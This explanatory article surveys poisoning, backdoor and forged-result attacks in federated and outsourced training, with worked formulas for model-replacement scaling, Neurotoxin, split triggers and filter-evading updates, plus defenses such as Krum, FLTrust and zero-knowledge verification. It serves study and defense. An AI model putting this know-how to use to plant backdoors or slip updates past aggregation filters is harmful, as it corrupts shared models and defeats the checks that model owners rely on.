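# Poisoning, backdoors and forged results in federated and outsourced training, and the case for verifiable machine learning

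## What are federated and outsourced training, and what would it mean to verify them?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the current model to several clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains it further on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. In outsourced training, a simpler commercial arrangement, a customer hires another party to train a model and receives the finished product. In both cases the recipient cannot watch the computation and often cannot see the training data. A participant can exploit this to spoil the model, plant hidden behaviour in it, or hand over a result it never computed. Verifiable machine learning is research into ways for each party to prove that it did the agreed work, usually by cryptographic means and without exposing private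 data.

Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016 for training on mobile devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened it to any setting in which several clients solve a learning problem together, coordinated by a central server, while keeping their raw data local and sending only narrowly scoped updates. By then Google was using the method for its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple was using it for keyboard suggestions and recognising the phrase "Hey Siri".

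### One federated round

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them so that the model makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write a single round of federated training as follows:

G' = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

G is the shared model at the start of the round, and G' is the shared model at the end. The server picks m of the federation's n clients at random for the round, and the sum Σ runs over those m. L_i is the local model that client i gets by training on its own data. The client sends only its update, the difference L_i − G. The global learning rate η sets how far the shared model moves in one round. If η equals n/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m and G' is exactly the average of the m local models. A smaller η moves the shared model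 a shorter distance in the same direction.

To get from G to L_i, the client copies the shared model and splits its data into batches. For each batch b it then performs the step

L ← L − lr · ∇ℓ(L, b)

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the batch, ∇ℓ is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and lr is the local learning rate, or step size. Subtracting the gradient therefore lowers the error. One pass through all the client's batches is an epoch, and the server prescribes how many epochs a client should run.

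Suppose a model has a single parameter, and its shared value G is 10. The federation has n = 100 clients, 4 of them are selected, and η = 25, so η/n is 1/4. The four clients train and reach 12, 11, 9 and 12, so their updates are 2, 1, −1 and 2. These add up to 4, and a quarter of that is 1, so the new shared model is 11. Real federations do this for millions of parameters and repeat it many times. For systems built on phones, Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices in a round, 500 to 10,000 rounds and one to ten days of training as typical orders of magnitude.

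### Outsourced training in the same notation

In outsourced training, the customer gives a hired trainer a starting model G, a dataset and the training settings. The trainer sets L = G, applies the same gradient step to batch after batch and sends back L, which the customer adopts as the new model G' = L. This is the federated formula with a single client (n = m = 1 and η = 1), so no other client's contribution dilutes the trainer's.

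*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual contract, in which the customer specifies the network architecture, the number of epochs and an accuracy threshold, and pays a fee for the finished model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that in some contracts the trainer also contributes a private dataset, or a private pretrained model to be adapted to the customer's data. The customer then lacks some of the inputs, so it could not repeat the training even with unlimited computing power.

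### Who can cheat, and what each party controls

As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, a malicious client controls its local data and its local training procedure, including the learning rate and number of epochs. It can also edit the parameters of the finished local model before sending anything, and change its behaviour from one round to the next. It cannot change the server's rule for combining updates or the training of the honest clients.

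A malicious server can read every message it receives, in every round, and can tamper with the process. It chooses which clients take part, computes the sum of their updates and distributes the result, so it can leave some updates out or, as Xing and colleagues note, return a model that is not the combination of the updates. Even a server that follows the rules may try to learn about clients' data, and Avent and colleagues warn that an update can be enough to infer a training example that the client holds.

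A hired trainer controls the entire run, including which of the customer's examples it uses and in what order, how many steps it performs, the parameters it returns and the accuracy it reports for them. Xing and colleagues note that a trainer might cheat to save on computing. Another possible motive is sabotage.

A data supplier controls only the examples and their labels, not the training code. It may be a vendor, a public website or the customer itself. *Sok* (Korneev and Ramon, 2024), a survey of verifiable protocols for federations of organisations, has a separate category, called a forger, for a participant with roughly this power. A forger may substitute different data but otherwise follows the protocol. The roles can also overlap, since every client in a federation supplies the data for its own training.

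### Poisoning, backdoors and forged results

Data poisoning means corrupting the training examples while following the training procedure. Suppose a federation trains a model to recognise traffic signs, and one client relabels its photographs of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The client then carries out every step of the computation correctly, training for the prescribed number of epochs at the prescribed learning rate and submitting the resulting update.

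In update poisoning, which the literature often calls model poisoning, the attacker crafts the submitted update directly. In the round above, the fourth client's honest update was 2. If it sends −40 instead, the four updates sum to −38 and average −9.5, so the shared model ends up at 0.5 instead of 11. The client can do this without any data or training.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and makes the model learn to label them as birds. The attacker can later add the same mark, called the trigger, to any picture of a green car to have the model misclassify it. Some backdoors need no altered input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a model that labels every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. They call this a semantic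 backdoor because the trigger is a feature of the scene itself. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A test on ordinary pictures may show nothing wrong, since the attacker wants the model to stay accurate on everything else.

A forged result is an update, model, metric or training record that a participant submits with a false claim about the work that produced it. A trainer contracted to run 100 epochs might run five and report an invented accuracy figure. In a federation that pays for contributions, a client might copy another client's update and collect the reward. Such a client is called a free-rider.

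These terms overlap. An attacker can use either data poisoning or update poisoning to install a backdoor or to wreck the model's accuracy. A poisoned update is also a forged result, because the client passes it off as the product of training. A client with poisoned data still does the training it claims to have done, so a check on the computation alone can catch the −40 but miss the relabelled stop signs.

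### A few known organisations or many anonymous devices

How much one cheat matters depends on the federation. Researchers distinguish cross-silo federations, whose clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, from cross-device federations, whose clients are phones and other consumer devices. Avent and colleagues give these typical characteristics:

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
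| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Identity | the server can address each client by name | no client identifiers |
| Participation | a client may take part in every round | a client will probably take part only once per task |
| Reliability | clients are almost always available | 5 per cent or more drop out of a round |

An adversary with one client may be insignificant among millions of devices, Avent and colleagues observe, and yet have enormous impact among a handful of organisations. With equal weights, one client in a round of four supplies a quarter of the average; in a round of a thousand it supplies a thousandth. (The dilution helps only against updates of ordinary size. A large enough number gets through any average.)

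Korneev and Ramon assume that a cross-silo client is an identifiable organisation that cares about its reputation, can be held liable for fraud and owns powerful computers. An anonymous phone user, by contrast, can drop out or break the rules at any time and is hard to penalise. They concede that liability may reduce the need for technical countermeasures, but they still want verification as a reason to trust the result.

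Practitioners seem to rely on contracts for trust between organisations. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects in healthcare, finance and research. They found that adoption between organisations remains limited and that the most prominent production systems are cross-device ones, run by technology companies with large user networks of their own. To establish trust between organisations, they list a central coordinator and legal contracts, along with cryptographic methods for cases where the parties do not trust one another. Cross-silo clients are therefore the ones best able to prove their work, but they also have contracts as a serious alternative to proofs.

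### What verification would establish

Avent and colleagues define verifiability as the ability of a client or the server to prove to the others that it has done its task faithfully, without revealing the private data it used. Korneev and Ramon apply the same requirement to the whole system, calling a federation verifiable if selected parties can check that every participant carried out its tasks without deviation.

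Xing and colleagues reject the obvious check, which is to ask for all the inputs and repeat the computation. They argue that this would reveal the data that federated learning exists to protect, and leave the recipient with the computation and communication it wanted to avoid. A useful proof must therefore hide the data and take less work to check than the computation takes to repeat.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that such a proof might establish. Computational integrity means that an output came from running a given program on a given input. Data integrity, as the paper uses the term, means that the input came from a given source. In the paper's example, a system can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. In training, computational integrity amounts to honest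 execution, which is running exactly the agreed procedure on the declared inputs, whatever those inputs are. Data integrity amounts to provenance, which is authenticated evidence of where the data came from and who vouches for them. Neither property guarantees that the stop signs in the data are labelled correctly.

### Commitments

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every proposal. The simplest is the commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of hidden data. A client can publish a commitment to its dataset before training starts, which prevents it from swapping the data later. According to Korneev and Ramon, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that nobody can find different data that match it.

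A toy version uses remainders. To commit to a number v, a client picks a random number r, computes 2^v · 3^r and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The first client in the example round has the update 2. With r = 5, it gets 4 · 243 = 972 and publishes the remainder, 6. This hides the update because for every v from 0 to 10, some r gives the same remainder. The client can later reveal v and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

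The scheme is not binding with numbers this small, because 2^1 · 3^1 is also 6 and the client could later claim that its update was 1. Real schemes use numbers so large that finding a second answer is computationally infeasible.

Some commitments are also homomorphic, which means that one can combine them without opening them. The second client commits to its update of 1 with r = 3 and gets 8. Multiplying the two published values gives 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. This is the commitment to the sum of the updates, 3, with the sum of the random numbers, 8. An observer can therefore check a claimed total against the commitments without seeing the individual updates.

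### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about hidden data is true. It has three defining properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover can get it accepted only with negligible probability.
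- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Xing and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Schnorr protocol, in which the prover shows that it knows a secret exponent. Take remainders after division by 23 again, with 2 as the base, so that the powers of 2 repeat after every 11 steps and exponents wrap around at 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and it publishes y = 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. The exchange then runs like this:

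1. The prover picks a random number, say r = 4, and sends t = 2^4 = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say c = 3.
3. The prover sends s = r + c·x = 4 + 21 = 25, which wraps around to 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s equals t · y^c. The left side is 8. On the right, 16 · 13^3 also leaves 8, and the verifier accepts.

An honest prover always passes, because both sides of the check equal 2 raised to the power r + c·x. A prover that does not know x can choose a t that works for one particular challenge, but the chance of receiving that challenge is 1 in 11 here and negligible at realistic sizes. A prover that could answer two different challenges for the same t could use the difference between the answers to calculate x, so it must effectively know the secret already. The verifier learns nothing about x, because anyone can choose s and c first and then calculate a matching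 t. A record made this way looks the same as a real one, so the exchange convinces the verifier only because the prover has to send t before seeing c.

Provers can also create a proof without interacting with a verifier. They compute the challenge themselves by hashing y and t with a function whose output they cannot control, then publish the whole proof as one message that anyone can check.

A statement about machine learning, such as "this committed update results from the prescribed training steps on this committed dataset", has the same form as "I know x" but is far longer. To prove it, designers rewrite the training computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. This is awkward because neural networks calculate with fractions and use functions that are neither sums nor products. A proof that covers an entire training run in this way is called a proof of training.

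### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation, by contrast, protects clients from a curious server by ensuring that it learns only the sum of their updates. Suppose the four clients in the example form a ring, and each neighbouring pair agrees on a secret number, or mask: 5 for clients one and two, 7 for two and three, 3 for three and four, and 4 for four and one. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Client one sends 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, client two sends 1 − 5 + 7 = 3, client three sends −1 − 7 + 3 = −5, and client four sends 2 − 3 + 4 = 3. The server adds these numbers and gets the correct sum, 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It cannot tell that the three clients who sent a 3 had updates of 2, 1 and 2.

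In practice the masks are random numbers from a very large range, and the sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so every message looks equally random. Protocols also need a way to repair the sum when a client drops out and its neighbours' masks no longer cancel.

This procedure does not check whether clients report their updates honestly. If client four had submitted −40, the masks would still have cancelled, and the server would have seen a total of −38 with no way to tell which client caused it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that secure aggregation makes their backdoor attack easier.

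### The surveys' case for verifiable machine learning

The surveys of the field present these attacks as the reason it exists. Xing and colleagues start from the fact that participants in a distributed system have no access to each other's data and computation. A performer could, for example, implant a backdoor through poisoning, or free-riders could submit results without doing the computation. Peng and colleagues consider the cloud market, where providers may train on the wrong data or use fabricated results to pass off a poor model, and attackers may pose as customers to slip a backdoor into a provider's model. They add that federated learning by itself neither prevents poisoned updates nor proves that clients and server performed their steps correctly.

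Both surveys date the field from SafetyNets, a 2017 system by Ghodsi and colleagues. It verified inference, the use of a finished model to make a prediction, but not training, and it did not keep the model private. The emphasis on inference has lasted. Xing and colleagues list 23 schemes for inference and only ten for training, although poisoning and backdoors enter a model while it trains. Another eleven schemes in their survey check the integrity of clients' models in federated learning, which is closer to the stated threat. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the argument, since a participant can run the agreed training on a dishonest dataset and still produce a valid proof.

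## How do poisoned updates and backdoors enter a federated model?

### Flipped labels and stamped triggers

The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, as with the stop signs that a client relabelled as speed-limit signs. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) likewise relabelled 512 images from class 5 as class 9. Each gradient step lowers the error measured against the labels in the data, so on these images it moves the parameters towards the wrong answer.

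Trigger stamping combines a false label with a mark on the picture. In one experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues stamped the same small pattern of pixels on 5 pictures in every batch of 64 and labelled them as birds, while the other 59 kept their true labels. The stamped pictures have little in common except the pattern, so training ties the pattern to the label "bird". The clean pictures keep the model accurate on pictures without the pattern. When batches had too few clean pictures, the model called most pictures birds, stamped or not.

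Averaging weakens both methods. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, G = 1.0, and all n = 10 clients in the federation take part in the round. With η = 1, the server adds a tenth of each update. The model has almost finished training, so the honest clients' updates are near zero. A malicious client trains on its poisoned examples and reaches X = 1.2, a value at which the backdoor works. Its update is 0.2, but the server adds only a tenth of that, so the new shared model is only 1.02. In later rounds the honest clients, whose data contain no backdoor, tend to push the parameter back.

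Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, measured this dilution on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. They divided the pictures among ten clients. One client tried to make the shared model misclassify a single picture by adding 1,000 copies of it, with the wrong label, to its own data. The copies made up about one in seven of that client's examples, but they had no effect on the shared model's answer. In earlier work, where one party trained the whole model, about 50 poisoned examples were enough.

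### Model replacement

The attacker can undo the dilution by enlarging its update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the full version of this model replacement, because the attacker's own model takes the place of the shared one. The size of the enlargement follows from the formula for a federated round, with the new shared model G' set equal to X, the attacker's backdoored model. Write L_a for the model it submits and S for the sum of the honest clients' updates. Then

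X = G + (η/n) [(L_a − G) + S]

and solving for L_a gives

L_a = (n/η)(X − G) + G − S

The attacker cannot see S, since the honest clients send their updates in the same round. Near the end of training it hardly needs to, because honest updates then point in different directions and largely cancel out. Dropping S leaves

L_a ≈ (n/η)(X − G) + G

In the example, n/η is 10, so the attacker submits 10 · (1.2 − 1.0) + 1.0 = 3.0. Its update is 2.0, which moves the average by 0.2 and makes the shared model 1.2. A small error in approximating S has little effect, because the server divides it by ten as well. If the honest updates added up to 0.5, the model would be 1.25. The approximation fails early in training. If each of the nine honest clients sent 0.3, S would be 2.7 and the model would be 1.47, well past X.

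An attacker that does not know n/η can raise its scaling factor from round to round and test the backdoor on each new shared model. A factor that is too small still moves the model part of the way, as in the example, where a factor of 5 takes it to 1.1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in their text experiments, where the exact factor was 100, that smaller factors also gave high success rates and much larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

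Replacement overwrites every parameter at once, so X has to perform the ordinary task well too. The attacker therefore starts from G, trains on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples, and uses a low learning rate so that X stays close to G. It can also add a penalty to the loss for anything that a filter might flag as unusual. If the replacement succeeds, the attacker has, for that round, the same control over the finished parameters that a hired trainer has.

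### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They divided 50,000 pictures unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker held pictures with the chosen feature. One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on other pictures. Data poisoning without scaling failed in the same test. In repeated attacks, scaling with 1 per cent of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent.

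These image results come from a narrow test. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 suitable green cars, 21 striped cars and 12 cars with striped walls behind them. The researchers held back three images for each feature and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three.

Their second task was word prediction, using the posts of 83,293 Reddit users. Each user was one client, and each round used 100 clients. The attacker wanted the model to complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with the word "delicious". The attacker needed to control 0.01 per cent of the clients, about eight users, for an average success rate of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed 400 malicious clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5 per cent, or about 2,000, according to its results section. By either count, scaling made each malicious client at least fifty times as effective.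 One scaled update could also plant ten such phrases at once, with a success rate of at least 90 per cent on each immediately afterwards.

Bhagoji and colleagues, working independently, had an attacker try to make the shared model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. In every round the attacker calculated a change to the model that would produce this answer and multiplied the change by ten, the number of clients. By the fourth round the shared model gave the wrong answer with 99 per cent confidence but still had good accuracy on other pictures. The attack worked faster when the attacker estimated S from the previous round instead of ignoring it, which raised confidence in the wrong answer in the second round from 63 to 82 per cent.

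Bhagoji and colleagues objected that Bagdasaryan's method, replacing the whole model, is ineffective before training has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues countered that Bhagoji's boosted attack must continue in every round to keep its effect, and that it changes the answer for only one picture. The Bagdasaryan group's own results partly support Bhagoji's objection. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, but those planted after the first 1,000 tended to last a long time.

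### Triggers split among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can also divide the trigger among them. In *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) split a pattern of small rectangles into pieces. Each malicious client stamps only its own piece on its pictures and gives them the target label. When the model is in use, the attacker stamps the complete pattern on a picture, although no client had that pattern in its training data. The complete pattern still worked better than any single piece, presumably because each piece pushes the averaged model towards the same label and these effects add up.

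On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the split trigger still had a success rate of 89 per cent 50 rounds after a scaled attack, compared with 21 per cent for the same pattern stamped whole. The comparison was unequal, however, because the split attack made four scaled submissions, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the undivided attack made one, in round 18.

Xie and colleagues also ran attacks without scaling, in which the server selected all the malicious clients in every round and filled the remaining places with honest ones. Random selection would rarely give an attacker this advantage. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random and 4 of the 100 are malicious, it will pick all four about once in 18,700 rounds.

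These unscaled attacks were not pure data poisoning either, although papers often call them that. On MNIST, the honest clients trained for one epoch, while the malicious clients trained for ten at half the learning rate. A server that could check the training settings would have grounds to reject such an update without knowing anything about the data.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Plain data poisoning can work, however, if the attacker chooses inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) calls the result an edge-case backdoor. It defines a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input x has probability P(x) ≤ p under the usual distribution of inputs, for some small p greater than zero. One such set has photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 includes plenty of aeroplanes, but none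 of that airline's. Another has sevens from old Swedish church records labelled as ones, and a third has favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative.

In the simplest version of the attack, the malicious client adds such examples to its dataset and runs the prescribed training unchanged. Averaging still dilutes the update, but no honest client has examples that would correct the error, so the small changes can accumulate over successive rounds. The attack was weak when the client's dataset contained too few rare examples or only rare examples, and the researchers recommend that they make up more than half of the poisoned dataset.

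Wang and colleagues tested edge-case attacks on five tasks, in simulated federations of 200 to 80,000 clients. They report that the backdoors take hold when 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients are malicious. With less frequent participation, the attack took longer but still succeeded if training went on long enough. Because the attack relies on rare inputs, it lost some strength when honest clients held half of the unusual examples with correct labels, and more when they held 90 per cent.

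The same paper offers a mathematical reason to expect that neural networks have room for such backdoors. A small, deliberate change to an input can make many models misclassify it. Suppose changes of size ε are enough to fool a model on k chosen inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, somebody could instead change the weights W of one layer to W', so that the model misclassifies the k inputs as they stand and keeps its answers on the other given examples. The necessary change is no larger than

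‖W − W'‖ ≤ ε √k / ρ

where ρ, the smallest singular value of the layer's activation matrix, measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. A model that is easier to fool therefore needs a smaller change to its weights. The proof has a demanding condition, though: the layer must have at least as many units as there are examples, chosen and ordinary together. That is rarely true of a full training set. The theorem makes backdoors plausible in large networks, but it does not guarantee one in a given deployed model.

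### How long a backdoor lasts

Training usually continues after the attacker has left, and honest updates gradually erase the backdoor. To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as how long the attack success rate stays above a threshold, normally 50 per cent, after the last malicious update.

They explain the decay with a backdoor that depends on a single weight, which the attacker has raised. If the ordinary task uses that weight too, an honest update will probably lower it again sooner or later. If the ordinary task hardly uses it, the backdoor can survive. This matters because most of the size of an honest update lies in a small fraction of the parameters. Their attack, Neurotoxin, therefore avoids those parameters:

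1. The attacker takes the shared model's change in the previous round as a forecast of the next honest update.
2. It marks the k per cent of parameters that changed most.
3. It trains on its poisoned data as usual, but sets the gradient to zero for every marked parameter.

If a model had only two parameters, and the last round changed them by 0.50 and 0.01, the attacker would leave the first alone and build the backdoor using only the second. In a real model, the attacker leaves alone only the small share of parameters that changed most, around 1 per cent, because excluding more makes the backdoor harder to train.

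Zhang and colleagues tested this on a next-word predictor with 8,000 Reddit users as clients, ten of them in each round. The attacker controlled one client in each round it joined, and the server limited the size of all updates. An ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds before its success rate fell below 50 per cent, while the Neurotoxin version lasted 67. The gains were larger for harder triggers. When a single common word triggered the suggestion of a racist sentence, Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's life from 32 rounds to 122. With a three-word trigger, it rose from 78 to 123.

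The attacker had to take part in many rounds to make backdoors last this long. In a larger test, with 100 clients per round, the attacker took part in 150 rounds and its backdoor lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary method. Its 150 updates were only one in 2,000 of the total. But in a federation of phones, each device will probably take part just once per task, so the attacker would need to control about 150 phones that the server happened to select.

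Backdoors also last longer with some triggers than with others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that word-prediction backdoors faded sooner when the trigger phrase was common, perhaps because honest users type the same phrase with ordinary endings. Even a poor backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single scaled update.

### Which attacks still work

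The early papers are hard to compare because each gave its attacker different opportunities. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for testing attacks under the same conditions. The attacker controls 10 per cent of the clients, and the server selects clients at random. Each malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every batch. The attack begins after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training.

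The table gives their results for a server that simply averages the updates. CIFAR-10 again has 100 clients. FEMNIST is a handwriting dataset with 3,550 writers, each of whom is a client. The success rate is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack ends in which the success rate is above 50 per cent, and 299 is effectively the maximum.

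| Attack | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success rate | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Split trigger | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

An ordinary stamped trigger thus still works fairly well at this share of malicious clients. Splitting the trigger weakened the attack, contrary to what Xie and colleagues had found. Dao and colleagues attribute this difference to random client selection, which breaks up the pieces' combined effect. When they put all attackers in the same round, as in the original arrangement, the split trigger became more successful and more durable.

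Attacks using rare inputs had mixed results. The lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 makes the attack look weaker than it was, because it hovered just under the threshold even while the attacker was active, peaking at 50.5 per cent. On FEMNIST, the same kind of attack lasted 150 rounds longer than the fixed trigger.

In the most successful attacks, A3FL and IBA, the attacker calculates which changes to a picture push the current shared model most strongly towards the target label, rather than using a fixed pattern. It then trains its local model with the resulting trigger. The attacks succeed partly because of weaknesses that honest training leaves in the shared model, which are not a backdoor in the usual sense. On CIFAR-10, an optimised trigger fooled the shared model up to 60 per cent of the time before any malicious client had poisoned its local model, so removing every malicious update would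 not bring that figure down to zero.

Model replacement also remains powerful when the server simply averages the updates it receives. When all the malicious clients sent scaled updates in one round, a fixed trigger succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 per cent on the handwriting task. Limiting the size of updates reduced both figures to 0.5 per cent or less. The attack depends on the server accepting oversized updates, like the 3.0 in the example.

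The server's learning rate affects how quickly a backdoor forms and how long it lasts. In the benchmark, a server that applied a larger share of each averaged update acquired the backdoor faster but also lost it faster once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor formed slowly but lasted longer. Dao and colleagues suggest a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

They also found mistakes in the code behind several published attacks. Many programs stamped the trigger onto the picture after preprocessing it, which an attacker could not do in the real world. The original A3FL program allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected this. The Neurotoxin program used the same poisoned data for training and testing. Neurotoxin's advantage also depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. With different datasets,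 each client avoids a different set of parameters, so together they change more of the parameters that honest training will overwrite.

The benchmark's 10 per cent would be one hospital in a federation of ten, but 100,000 phones in a federation of a million. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker controls less than 1 per cent of the devices in a federation of consumer devices. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations with no central server, where clients exchange updates with their neighbours, uses 3 malicious clients out of 20.

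Other recent work also gives the attacker fewer privileges than the first papers did. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), malicious clients go through the same random selection as honest ones and generally cannot see honest clients' updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than a slower method in which several clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds.

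The evidence is thinnest for federated fine-tuning of language models, where clients adapt an existing model to their own text. Dao and colleagues chose models with fewer than 20 million parameters because client devices have limited resources. Zhang and colleagues came closer with one task, next-word prediction with GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, but their most detailed comparisons use a smaller and older type of network. Backdoor lifespans measured in such models may not hold for models with billions of parameters, especially if clients train only a small set of added weights. All the honest updates would then change those few weights, which might leave Neurotoxin less unused space for a backdoor.

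## Why can the server not simply filter out the bad updates?

A server that sees each client's updates can discard suspicious ones or give them less weight when combining them with the others. This approach, called robust aggregation, works well against crude attacks such as model replacement. But honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers, and attackers can design updates that pass the filter. Privacy protections can also prevent the server from inspecting individual updates.

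### The main rules

Suppose a fifth client joins the four in the earlier example. Client four sends −40 instead of its honest update of 2, and the others send honest updates of 2, 1, −1 and 3. The shared model starts at 10. Plain averaging moves it by −35/5 = −7, to 3, whereas five honest updates would have moved it to 11.4.

The server applies the coordinate-wise median by sorting the submitted values for each parameter separately and taking the middle one. Here the order is −40, −1, 1, 2, 3, so the model moves by 1, to 11. Any value below 1 would have had the same effect as −40. The attacker still has some influence, since the median of the five honest updates is 2, not 1.

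To compute a trimmed mean, the server drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If it drops one at each end, it averages −1, 1 and 2, and the model moves to about 10.67.

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Given n updates, of which at most m are malicious, the server does the following:

1. It measures the distance from each update to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours.
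2. It squares these distances and adds them up to get the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

With n = 5 and m = 1, each update's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. The update 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2, the update −1 scores 4 + 9 = 13, and the update −40 scores 3,202. The server applies the update 2, which has the lowest score, and the model moves to 12. In a variant called Multi-Krum, the server averages several low-scoring updates.

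FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset, from which it computes its own update u₀. The server compares the direction of each client's update u_i with that of u₀ by cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The client's weight is max(0, cos(u_i, u₀)), and the server rescales every update to the length of u₀ before taking the weighted average. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that a server often has no such dataset and that collecting one conflicts with the purpose of federated learning.

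FLAME needs no clean data. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server groups updates that point in similar directions and rejects the outliers. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that is left.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Client three's −1 is an honest update. The client might be a hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's, which would make its data especially valuable. Yet its update has the worst Krum score of the four honest ones, and if the server's own update were positive, FLTrust would give it a weight of zero, the same as the −40. According to Hu and colleagues, a filter with a fixed sensitivity that is strict enough to find a well-hidden backdoor may also reject honest clients with unusual data, while a more lenient one may miss the backdoor.

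Malicious clients may send updates that resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do, because they are all working towards the same result. A rule that keeps the most similar updates can then favour the malicious ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Your Privacy My Cloak* when they tested Multi-Krum on handwritten digits, with 6 malicious clients among the 30 in each round. The server kept 98 per cent of the malicious updates and only 42 per cent of the honest ones. The honest clients had added random noise to protect their data, which made their updates differ more, but the malicious clients had not.

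### Updates designed to pass

In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg exploit the natural spread of honest updates. For each parameter, the malicious clients all submit

u* = μ − zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, which the attacker can estimate from the clients it controls. It chooses z so that a few honest clients are even further out. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are malicious. If 3 of the 12 honest values lie beyond u*, those 3 and the 8 malicious values form a majority, and the median is exactly u*. For values that follow a bell curve, z ≈ 0.67 is enough.

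Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks (2021) turn this into an optimisation problem. Let ū be the average of the honest updates u_1, u_2 and so on, and let p be a harmful direction, for example the opposite of ū. The attacker submits u* = ū + γp and looks for the largest γ that satisfies a limit on distance. For Min-Max, the limit is

max_i ‖u* − u_i‖ ≤ max_{i,j} ‖u_i − u_j‖

so the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. For Min-Sum, it is

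Σ_i ‖u* − u_i‖² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖u_i − u_j‖²

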